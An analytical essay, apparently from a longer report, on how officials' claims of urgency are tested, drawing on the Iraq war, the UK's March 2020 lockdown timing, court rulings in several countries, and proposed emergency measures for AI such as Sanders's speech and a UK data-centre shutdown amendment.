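The polls from this period support Posner and Vermeule on panic. If fear after 11 September had been the main cause of support for invading Iraq, support should have kept falling as the shock wore off. It fell to about 50 percent in August 2002, but then the administration began its campaign for war, and by March 2003 support had reached 66 percent. The timing suggests persuasion more than panic, but since officials did the persuading, this gives little reason to trust them.

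*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) explains the failure differently, arguing that neither presidential power nor public fear accounts for it. It points out that opponents of the war were a majority in early 2002, but were silenced and then defeated. If that is right, publishing the caveats might not have been enough, because opponents would still have been afraid to use them.

### Speed and rehearsed procedure

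Posner and Vermeule treat procedure as something that slows officials down. *In Case of Emergency*, by the legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2009), disputes this with a story about his daughter, who lay in a coma after a fall. Two nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One held the bag of blood and the other her chart. They read the details aloud to each other, then swapped and read them again.

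The nurses followed their script because time was short. People make more mistakes when they hurry, and the wrong blood can kill a patient. Holmes concludes that a government fighting terrorists also needs rules, because it too can harm itself by acting on a mistake. He adds that money and trained people are scarce, so a measure against one threat usually leaves less for other threats. A government that hurries into the wrong war therefore loses security as well as liberty. Holmes also argues in *Rules for Calamity and Crisis* that breaking inherited rules creates enemies, because people who think they may be attacked whatever they do have little reason to stay peaceful.

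Holmes accepts that emergency rules can get in the way if people follow them too rigidly. A defender of deference could add that hospitals give transfusions every day and know which mistakes to expect, while a government may face a new kind of threat. The nurses' check also takes seconds, while a debate in Congress takes days. The comparison works best for short checks that are always worth making, such as asking whether any agency disagrees, and a member of Congress could have read the dissents on Iraq in an afternoon.

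Elaine Scarry argues that people should do the slow thinking before an emergency. *Emergency Thinking* (The Rumpus, 2011), an introduction to an interview about her book *Thinking in an Emergency*, describes how she compares different countries' responses to disasters and distinguishes scaring people from preparing them. Without preparation, a frightened public has nothing to do but hand power to someone else.

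The Christian Century reports Scarry's argument that even nuclear war would be the product of particular habits, such as the constant patrols of fourteen American submarines, each carrying the equivalent of 4,000 Hiroshima bombs. The patrols show that rehearsal and speed go together. They also show a weakness in her case, because the crews rehearse carrying out an order rather than questioning it, and preparation protects the public only if the drill includes a check.

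Legislatures can decide in advance who must see the evidence, how quickly a committee can meet and how long a first grant of power lasts. Such planning is practical, since Britain's Home Office had a plan ready before the Birmingham bombings of 1974, although it kept that plan from Parliament.

### Who gets the blame

Even well-informed legislators may not check a claim carefully, because wrongly waiting is riskier for them than wrongly granting a power. If they vote to wait and an attack follows, everyone can see the victims and the vote, whereas the harm from an unnecessary power is spread over many people and often stays secret for years. Voters do sometimes punish legislators for granting such a power. Hillary Clinton's vote for the Iraq war hurt her in the 2008 Democratic primaries, but that was more than five years later, after thousands of American deaths.

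Expected blame can greatly affect a legislator's decision. In the earlier example of a broad power, a legislator who weighed all harms equally would act at once only if a week's delay added more than 1.4 percent to the chance of disaster. A legislator who expected ten times as much blame for each unit of harm from a disaster as from a needless power would act at once if the delay added more than 0.14 percent. That legislator would rush through many powers when the public would be better off if the legislature took a week to consider them.

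Officials face the same pressure more strongly because preventing attacks is their job. An official can therefore overstate a deadline out of fear of being the person who failed to warn, even without wanting more power. The Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation adds a material motive: expansive security policies concentrate benefits on a few groups and spread the costs over everyone else. Deferring to officials would leave the decision with the people who have the strongest reasons to act too hastily.

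But politicians have a strong incentive to wait when a measure would hurt everyone immediately and the danger is still hard to see. According to the same chapter, governments are often slow to react to new threats, even though they exaggerate familiar ones.

### States of emergency across countries

Single cases can't show whether emergency powers usually do more good than harm. Some scholars have tried to find out by comparing many countries. About nine in ten constitutions provide for a state of emergency, which typically shifts power to the executive and restricts civil rights. At least 137 countries had one between 1985 and 2014, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*

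Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That figure comes from a draft, and it is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 5 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be about 8 percent, so most democracies would still not erode.

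In a revised version of *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) explain why they expected a link between states of emergency and democratic erosion. A state of emergency lets a leader bypass democratic limits while appearing to obey the constitution. They applied their finding to President Trump's border emergency in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. They warned of real risks but noted that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's had been.

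A second line of research concerns what emergency powers achieve. In *Emergencies*, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the number of advantages each constitution gives the executive in an emergency with deaths from natural disasters. They found that more people died where the executive had more advantages, even after controlling for the severity of the disaster. We would expect fewer deaths if concentrated power improved emergency management.

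Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this result. Of the explanations they considered in *Emergencies* (2022), they thought the most plausible was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. However, presidential democracies saved more lives in disasters than parliamentary ones, which helps the case for a strong executive.

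*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13 percent, as unconstitutional. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Perhaps governments skip that step when they are in a hurry, or perhaps having more requirements gives them more rules to break.

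None of these correlations shows that officials manufactured the urgency. A war or an economic collapse can cause both a declaration and a decline in democracy. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, notes that a crisis usually comes before the declaration. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency as part of that plan, in which case the decline would explain the declaration. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison with a fever allows for this, because they say states of emergency may be a symptom of decline and may also speed it up.

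The disaster study avoids part of this problem, since no government causes an earthquake. But countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways, such as how well they enforce building codes. And even if the pretext explanation is right, those governments misused a real emergency, which is different from inventing a deadline.

Counting declarations also misses powers that governments take without declaring an emergency. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the government used emergency measures and a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, but it also relied on presidential orders and counter-terrorism laws that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers emergency powers as one way terrorist attacks might weaken a democracy. The essay tentatively concludes that terrorism is most likely to do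 so by speeding up the development of the state and by corroding democratic politics.

### Acting too late in March 2020

Britain's response to Covid-19 is strong recent evidence that waiting can be a worse mistake than acting too soon. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March 2020, but did not announce a compulsory lockdown until 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

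The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled how the virus spread through the community, hospitals and care homes, fitted the model to data on deaths, tests and admissions, and then changed the date of the lockdown in the model.

| Lockdown in England | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95 percent range |
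|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Timing matters this much because an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially. At the start, each infected person was passing the virus to nearly three others, so a week's delay left far more people infected when the restrictions began. The central estimate is that each day of that week led to about 3,300 more deaths. Few officials who have demanded haste could show that waiting would do as much harm.

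*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and estimated about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if the measures had come a week earlier. It also suggested that the time in full lockdown could have fallen from 69 days to 35. The second model adds some support, but both assume that people would have responded to the same measures in much the same way a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths.

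The inquiry overstated how certain the number was when its summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. Writing for the statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson (February 2026) objected that this wording could mislead the public. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the scenario started both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the effect of introducing all the measures sooner, and it can't show how much of the benefit came from compulsion.

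Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, admitted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and argued that a "what if" scenario can't support a historical verdict. They were right that nobody can test how the public would have behaved, but wrong to say that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

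Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) make a deeper criticism in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*. People who die of Covid usually do so weeks after catching it, so deaths can keep rising after infections have started to fall. Wood and colleagues used the dates of death to estimate when the victims had caught the virus, and found that infections in England had probably peaked before the first lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun gave a similar result.

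In the same analysis of nine other countries, only two lockdowns, Belgium's first and Italy's second, coincided with the turning point. Governments impose lockdowns only while cases are rising, and every wave eventually falls, so a fall after a lockdown is weak evidence that the lockdown caused it. The statistician Simon Wood therefore calls the claim that about 20,000 deaths were avoidable "rather questionable".

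If Wood is right, compulsion was not needed to reverse the first wave, though he and his colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster. That would not mean the government had time to spare. If infections peaked before 23 March, it was because people were already changing their behaviour, partly on official advice, and earlier advice could have brought the peak forward. The inquiry said that if restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. The disagreement is mostly about which power the government needed, and much less about how quickly it had to act.

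Wood and colleagues also estimate that the whole response cost at least ten times as much for each year of life saved as Britain's health service normally pays for a drug. That is a serious argument against long restrictions, but a weaker one against early restrictions if acting early would have made them shorter.

The inquiry blamed the delay in locking down in March 2020 on misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. Scientific advisers had also been cautious. The BBC's Hugh Pym reported from the inquiry's findings that efforts to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but that the experts did not know how far it had spread, and the chief medical officer did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. Parliament and the courts did not cause the delay. Ministers already had the legal power to impose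 a lockdown, and they used a 1984 public health act to do so before Parliament had voted on the rules.

The executive was therefore slow and badly informed in the kind of crisis in which Posner and Vermeule recommend trusting it. Deferring to officials would have made matters worse, because they were saying there was time. An independent check can expose false reassurance as well as false alarm. The inquiry wants Parliament to scrutinise emergency powers more closely.

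This alarm was true and the danger to the country was urgent, but officials still considered exaggerating the threat to individuals. On 22 March, a group of behavioural scientists advised the government that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among complacent people, using emotional messages. Wood and colleagues point out that many of those people were young and correctly believed that their own risk was low.

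### Why nobody knows how often these claims are false

The best-known urgency claims are a poor guide to the rest. Historians and investigators spend decades on cases where officials deceived a legislature into war, but there is no scandal to investigate if a warning was true, the legislature acted on it, and nothing terrible happened. A true alarm usually becomes famous only if somebody ignored it, as happened with warnings about COVID-19 in early 2020.

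A successful response can look like a mistake. If Britain had locked down on 16 March and half as many people had died, critics could have cited the low death toll as evidence that the government had overreacted.

Some deceptions stay hidden too. The army's original report on Japanese Americans and the NSA's history of the Gulf of Tonkin each took about four decades to become public, and nobody knows how many similar files are still closed or have been destroyed.

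The numbers below are invented, but they show how little the famous cases reveal. Each column describes 1,000 urgency claims.

| | If 10% are false | If 40% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 400 |
| Share of false claims exposed | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Famous deceptions | 50 | 50 |
| True claims | 900 | 600 |
| Share of true claims that become famous | 2% | 3% |
| Famous true alarms | 18 | 18 |

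The public would see the same 68 famous cases in both columns, and about three-quarters of them would be deceptions. Someone who judged by those cases would think most urgency claims were false, even though nine in ten of the claims in the first column would be true.

To estimate the real rate, researchers would need a list that includes the forgotten cases, such as every bill a government rushed through Parliament, and would have to compare each claim with what officials knew at the time. The 853 declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues collected come closest to such a list, but his team checked whether each one was lawful, which doesn't show whether the government was honest about the danger. A government can lie while following every rule, or break its constitution in a real emergency.

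Without that research, a sceptic can't say that officials usually exaggerate how little time is left. Posner and Vermeule can't show that officials are usually right about it either, and their case for deference depends on how well officials do on average.

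## How courts and statutes test claims of urgency

Nobody knows how often officials are right about deadlines, but judges still have to decide individual cases. In several countries the law makes urgency a condition of using a power, and courts have struck down rules and decrees that failed to meet it. Judges and other reviewers keep returning to five questions:

- Did the officials know of the problem earlier?
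- Did they act as if time were short?
- How long would the ordinary route have taken?
- Does each power match the deadline?
- What evidence did they record at the time?

### Officials who knew earlier and waited

An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before adopting it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets the agency skip this step for "good cause", for example if consultation would be impracticable, but it must state its reasons in the rule. Courts read the exception narrowly, and they count an agency's own delay against it. Otherwise an agency could wait until just before a deadline and then claim it had no time to consult.

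A federal appeals court applied this principle in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NHTSA* (2018). The agency that fines carmakers for missing fuel economy standards was due to raise its fines in July 2017. It had postponed the increase three times since January when it suspended it indefinitely without inviting comments, partly because the July date was so close. The court struck down the suspension because the agency had chosen the July date itself and could have consulted the public during the months of postponement.

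Delay doesn't always defeat a claim of urgency. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the health department require Covid-19 vaccination for staff at federally funded hospitals without consulting first. The challengers pointed out that the department had taken two months to issue the rule, but the majority replied that this was not too long to prepare 73 pages. The majority sensibly distinguished time spent drafting from inaction.

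Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred or is about to, that the regulations are necessary, and that they are needed urgently. If existing law covers the problem, ministers must have a reason not to rely on it, such as a risk of serious delay. The regulations must also be proportionate to the emergency.

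No government has used these powers, so no court has interpreted the urgency condition. In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the Act did not suit Covid-19, because ministers had known about the problem early enough to pass a new law. On that reading, a government that sees a crisis coming cannot use the Act. Ministers instead imposed the lockdown under public health law, which gave Parliament 28 days to approve the regulations, compared with seven under the 2004 Act. A strict test of urgency can therefore lead officials to use a power with weaker checks.

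### How long the legislature would need

Argentina's constitution forbids the president from making laws, but since 1994 it has allowed "decrees of necessity and urgency" when exceptional circumstances make it impossible to pass a law through the ordinary procedure. Even then, a decree may not deal with criminal law, taxes, elections or political parties.

In 1996 President Carlos Menem of Argentina used emergency decrees to take family allowances away from better-paid workers. One of them, Ezio Verrocchi, sued. In *Verrocchi* (1999) the Supreme Court ruled that a president may legislate by decree only if war or a natural disaster keeps legislators from reaching the capital to meet, or if a problem needs a solution sooner than Congress could pass one. Convenience is not enough, so a president may not issue a decree merely because he expects to lose a vote or because a decree is quicker.

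The second situation requires comparing how soon the harm would come with how long Congress would need to act, so a government can't establish it just by describing how bad a crisis is.

In *Consumidores Argentinos* (2010), the same court struck down a March 2002 decree that had changed the law on insurance companies, after a consumer group challenged it. Argentina's economy was collapsing when the decree was issued, but the judges noted that it permanently rewrote an Act of Congress rather than temporarily helping insurers through the crisis.

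### Clauses that don't match the emergency

The Italian government can issue decree-laws in "extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". They take effect at once but lapse as if they had never existed unless Parliament converts them into law within 60 days. Governments avoided this deadline by reissuing lapsed decrees until the Constitutional Court banned the practice in 1996.

The court strikes down a decree-law for lack of urgency only if the lack is evident, which leaves governments wide discretion. But it will do so even after Parliament has converted the decree into law. Otherwise, any government with a majority could make up for a false claim of urgency by winning a vote.

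In 2007, Italy's Constitutional Court annulled a decree-law provision for lack of urgency for the first time. The provision, part of a 2004 decree-law on local government finance and administration, let politicians stay in local office after a conviction for one form of embezzlement. The judges found that it had nothing to do with the problems the decree was supposed to solve. They added that a government does not prove urgency by asserting it in the preamble. In 2013 the court also rejected an attempt to reorganise Italy's provinces by decree-law, reasoning that a structural reform of that kind was not a response to an emergency.

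In 2007, Italian judges checked the urgency of each clause separately. This approach addresses the most common fault of rushed anti-terror laws, which is that they include non-urgent provisions alongside urgent ones. British courts couldn't have done this with the 2014 data retention law, because they don't review how quickly Parliament passes an Act.

### What officials wrote down

Canada's Emergencies Act defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other law can deal with effectively. Cabinet used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022. Protesters against Covid-19 rules had occupied central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. Cabinet banned some public assemblies and ordered banks to freeze certain accounts. It ended the emergency nine days later.

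On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that Cabinet had acted unreasonably and beyond its legal authority. The judges allowed for the speed of events and gave Cabinet wide discretion, but they held it to the conditions in the Act. The Act required reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence. Cabinet had relied mostly on economic damage, and police had cleared most of the blockades under ordinary law.

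The written evidence was especially damaging to the government's case. Canada's security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade did not threaten national security. On 14 February the country's top civil servant asked for another assessment and told the prime minister in a memorandum that a more detailed one was coming separately. Cabinet acted without it, according to extracts from the judgment in *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters. The post's author had helped lawyers on the winning side. The court also refused to accept a reason that government lawyers offered only later, that soldiers lacked the training or equipment to help the police.

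A missing document doesn't prove that there was no danger. Police had found a cache of guns at the blockade in Coutts, Alberta. In 2023 the judge Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry that the Act required, reluctantly concluded that Cabinet had met the legal test. The appeal ruling may also not be final. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal. Written arguments will continue until May 2027.

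Missing records were also a problem in Brussels. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, normally has to assess the impact of an important proposal and consult the public, but its rules allow exceptions for "political urgency". Campaign groups complained that it had misused this exception for proposals on companies' environmental and human rights duties, migrant smuggling and farm subsidies. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration by the Commission.

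The Commission had never defined urgency, so its leaders could call anything urgent. Anjinho noted that it had called the company proposal urgent in some places and a "priority" in others, and that the two words don't mean the same thing. When she asked who had approved the exceptions, the Commission produced one email, which gave no reason, and no written decision for the other two cases. It published the evidence for the farm law seven months after the law passed.

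The Commission had some good arguments. Some of the farmers' protests had turned violent, and there was a real deadline for companies, which were about to face new obligations that the Commission wanted to postpone. It also argued that Parliament and the member states had confirmed the urgency of the farm law by passing it within two months. Their speed shows that politicians agreed with the change, but not that waiting would have done harm. The migrant-smuggling proposals, supposedly too urgent for an impact assessment in November 2023, were still not law two years later, though by then the Commission was not solely responsible for the delay.

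The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the company proposal. Officials can rush a process without needing to, so this haste is weak evidence of a real deadline unless something was due to happen on Monday.

In reply, the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions. It also gave four factors for judging urgency, which the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) lists. Three are useful: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting at once, and legal deadlines. The fourth, a "political context creating a need for urgent action", is close to circular. Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026 but found the promises still unclear. The campaign group The Good Lobby points out that the ombudsman's findings are only advisory.

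### American emergencies with no definition

The US National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency, so it gives judges no standard for testing a president's declaration. When opponents of the border wall sued in 2019, judges mostly examined whether the spending laws President Trump relied on allowed spending on a wall, and seldom asked whether there was an emergency.

Congress meant to supervise emergencies itself, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers end one by a vote that the president could not veto. After the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of vote in 1983, Congress changed the procedure to require a law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Congress voted to end the border emergency in 2019, but Trump vetoed the measure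 and the House failed to override him.

Presidents can also keep using an emergency declaration after its stated reason has faded. Goitein recounts that in 2025 Trump announced that the "invasion" at the southern border was over. Weeks later, he used the emergency he had declared over it to transfer federal land along the border to the Defense Department. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term.

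### What the tariff ruling left open

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), one of the laws a president can use after declaring an emergency, does contain a test. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. In April 2025 Trump used the act to impose tariffs on nearly every country, citing trade deficits that he described in the order as "large and persistent". Congress had had years to act on such deficits. The government argued that courts could not review the declaration.

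On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The majority therefore did not need to decide whether the trade deficits were an emergency, or whether courts may review that question. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned the government's claim that emergency declarations are unreviewable, but neither accepted nor rejected it.

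Three of the six, including Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants to hand over a power of great economic and political importance. The government wanted an exception for emergency laws, and the three justices refused. The other three in the majority reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, so the part of the opinion on the doctrine lacked a majority of the court.

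In *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Ilya Somin, who helped bring one of the cases, welcomed the result but called the question of deference crucial and unresolved. The question arose again within hours of the ruling, when Trump imposed new tariffs under a 1974 trade law that requires a serious international payments problem. Somin argued that no such problem existed, and that the law would become another unlimited grant of power if judges accepted the president's word that one did.

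The 1974 law at least limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) explains that the other tariff laws available to Trump also require findings or procedures, or set time limits, which may be why the administration preferred IEEPA. The ruling did not test any claim of urgency, but it pushes presidents towards these narrower laws. In an essay on Notice & Comment, the law professor Elena Chachko proposes that judges do this more generally by presuming that a broad emergency statute does not grant a new power if a more specific law would ordinarily cover the action.

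### A test based on consensus

In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Katerina Linos, who both teach law at Berkeley, had earlier proposed a test for emergency measures that change society permanently. Courts usually ask whether an emergency measure is necessary and proportionate, which makes sense if the aim is to get back to normal, but a measure meant to transform the economy will always fail that test. Chachko and Linos would instead require that the measure have broad agreement across parties and institutions and not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They would also keep time limits.

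By their account, President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because Bush, President-elect Obama and leaders of both parties supported it. Trump's border wall and Biden's student debt plan fail. Several EU measures pass because nearly all 27 member states agreed to them.

Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, object that a crisis produces consensus by frightening people and silencing critics. They also think people interpret the standard to suit themselves. The Senate had voted down a bailout of the carmakers, and many Republicans opposed one, so the rescue is an odd example of broad agreement. And a democracy can already measure consensus by passing a law. Schmidt and Kimbrell work for Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to limit emergency powers.

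Chachko and Linos reply that the rule on vulnerable groups guards against agreement born of fear, and that time limits keep such agreement from becoming permanent. The first point holds for the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942, which had wide support and fell on one minority, but not for the Tonkin resolution, which passed almost unanimously and singled out no group of Americans. That vote doesn't show whether officials told the truth about the attack or about how soon Congress had to decide. The test may help judges decide whether a measure is legitimate, but it can't replace an inquiry into how much time there was.

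### Making emergencies lapse

Legislators can also limit false claims without asking a judge to detect them, by deciding in advance what happens if nobody votes.

| System | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament |
| Canadian public order emergency | Ends after 30 days |
| Italian decree-laws | Lapse after 60 days, as if never in force |
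| Argentine decrees, under a 2006 law | Stay in force unless both chambers reject them |
| US National Emergencies Act | Lasts a year at a time, for as long as the president renews it |
| Proposed ARTICLE ONE Act (US) | Ends after 30 days |

Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the last of these in August 2026 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). A president could still declare an emergency at once, but both the declaration and the powers used under it would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Any member could force a vote, and senators could not block it by filibuster, according to Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

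The bill would move the burden from those who want to end an emergency to those who want to keep it. Trump's 2019 border emergency would probably have lapsed after a month, since Congress had already refused to pay for the wall. The bill would do less against a claim that also frightens legislators, because they would be voting within weeks of the event.

Similar proposals differ mainly in their deadlines. The Cato Institute has suggested a deadline of about 20 days, with a further vote for each yearly renewal. Somin and the law professor Joshua Braver also want judges to examine the claim of urgency more closely, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Deadlines and closer judicial review work well together, because a deadline limits the damage from a false claim that judges miss, and judges can step in before the deadline arrives.

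### Where judges do badly

When a government withholds its evidence of an emergency, judges can't test it. In the Belmarsh case of 2004, heard by the UK's highest court, most of the Law Lords accepted largely on trust that there was an emergency, because the government had chosen not to show them its secret evidence about the threat. A lower tribunal had seen that evidence, so the claim did not go entirely unchecked.

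American judges are also more lenient when an agency cites security. In January 2003 aviation officials adopted a rule, without public comment, that let them revoke the licences of pilots they considered security risks. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) a federal appeals court accepted that the officials had good cause to skip public comment, although 16 months had passed since the attacks of 11 September. An agency that regulated fuel economy would have struggled to justify that delay. The Supreme Court repeated in June 2025 that it would not "cavalierly interfere" with decisions on foreign affairs, as the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* notes.

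According to a Cato Institute commentary, courts have mostly refused to let Trump decide what a legal term such as "invasion" means, but have often deferred too much in other respects. When a government claims urgency, the greatest risk is that courts will defer to it on the facts, such as how many days remain before an attack.

Rulings also tend to come too late for the people affected. Argentina's Supreme Court took eight years to strike down the insurance decree. The American tariffs lasted more than ten months, and Canadian courts are still considering a nine-day emergency almost five years after it ended. Importers can ask for refunds, but people can no longer attend a protest that the government banned in 2022. Late rulings still have some value because they establish what the next government will have to prove.

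Judges can move faster when someone asks for a temporary order. In 2025 Trump sent the National Guard to Portland, Oregon, under a law that applies when a president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Goitein notes that there had been no violence in the weeks before, and that immigration officers had kept working. A federal judge blocked the deployment within about a week. According to a January 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that judge and another in Chicago applied a deferential standard and still ruled against the government. An appeals court first reversed the Portland decision because it found the judge had not been deferential enough. It then agreed to rehear the case, but the Supreme Court intervened before the appeals court could rule again.

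## AI emergencies declared or foreseen, and the powers sought

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". People use the word emergency both for fast incidents that officials would have to stop within hours, such as an AI system disabling a power grid, and for dangers that grow over years while legislators fail to act, such as companies building AI that nobody can control. Only fast incidents can justify letting officials act before a legislature has voted.

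### Sanders's speech

The speech changed no law, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency. A president who used the same words in a declaration would gain a great deal of power. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, Healy told Congress that most of the powers a declaration unlocks require "little more than the president's signature".

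Sanders was asking Congress to legislate. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written with Representative Greg Casar, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. It would also pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The bill went to a Senate committee in September and has not moved since. Sanders plans to reintroduce it next year, according to Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers by then.

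In the passages the press quoted, Sanders warned of "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" but did not say when harm might occur. The closest thing to a date in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) comes from a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That date is a few years away, and the harm is described only as a possibility.

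Sanders also admitted that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". In the Tonkin and Iraq cases, by contrast, officials hid the doubts.

At one point Sanders mixed the two kinds of emergency. Some weeks earlier, outages had disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal system at the National Security Agency. Sanders said they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services. The Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. If AI did cause them, that would be a reason to defend those networks at once, but a ban on superintelligence would not restore service.

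### A British power to shut down data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power for fast-moving incidents in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026). The amendment would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or individual AI systems that they host. ControlAI, which Computer Weekly describes as a campaign for stricter AI regulation, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it helped to propose the amendment and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

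The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system in a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it;
- the problem posed a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is one reasonably likely to disrupt essential services on a large scale, seriously damage national security, or cause severe, large-scale harm to human life.

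The first condition is a real safeguard because something must already have gone wrong, not merely been forecast. But the amendment does not require the harm to be imminent. A fault that might disrupt essential services in a year would qualify, even if Parliament could pass a law before then. The minister also would not have to show that a milder measure would fail.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to vote, and the shutdown would have no time limit. A data centre could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to stop it happening again.

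The amendment lets the High Court cancel some measures or award compensation, but only under a separate enforcement power, which applies when someone breaks the rules on data centres or seems about to. It provides no such route for challenging the shutdown order itself, so an operator would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

ControlAI stresses that the amendment could define superintelligence in law for the first time. The term appears only in a list of subjects ministers would have to report on to Parliament every six months. This is sensible, because it keeps Parliament informed about a slow-moving danger without making that danger grounds for a shutdown.

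MPs debated the amendment with many others on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill then went to a House of Lords committee, and the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (UK Parliament, 2026) sets out further changes. By early September peers were calling for a shutdown power too, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

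The UK government rejected a proposed "kill switch" for dangerous AI. On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. The government's opposition makes the proposal unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the power would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligence built in the United States.

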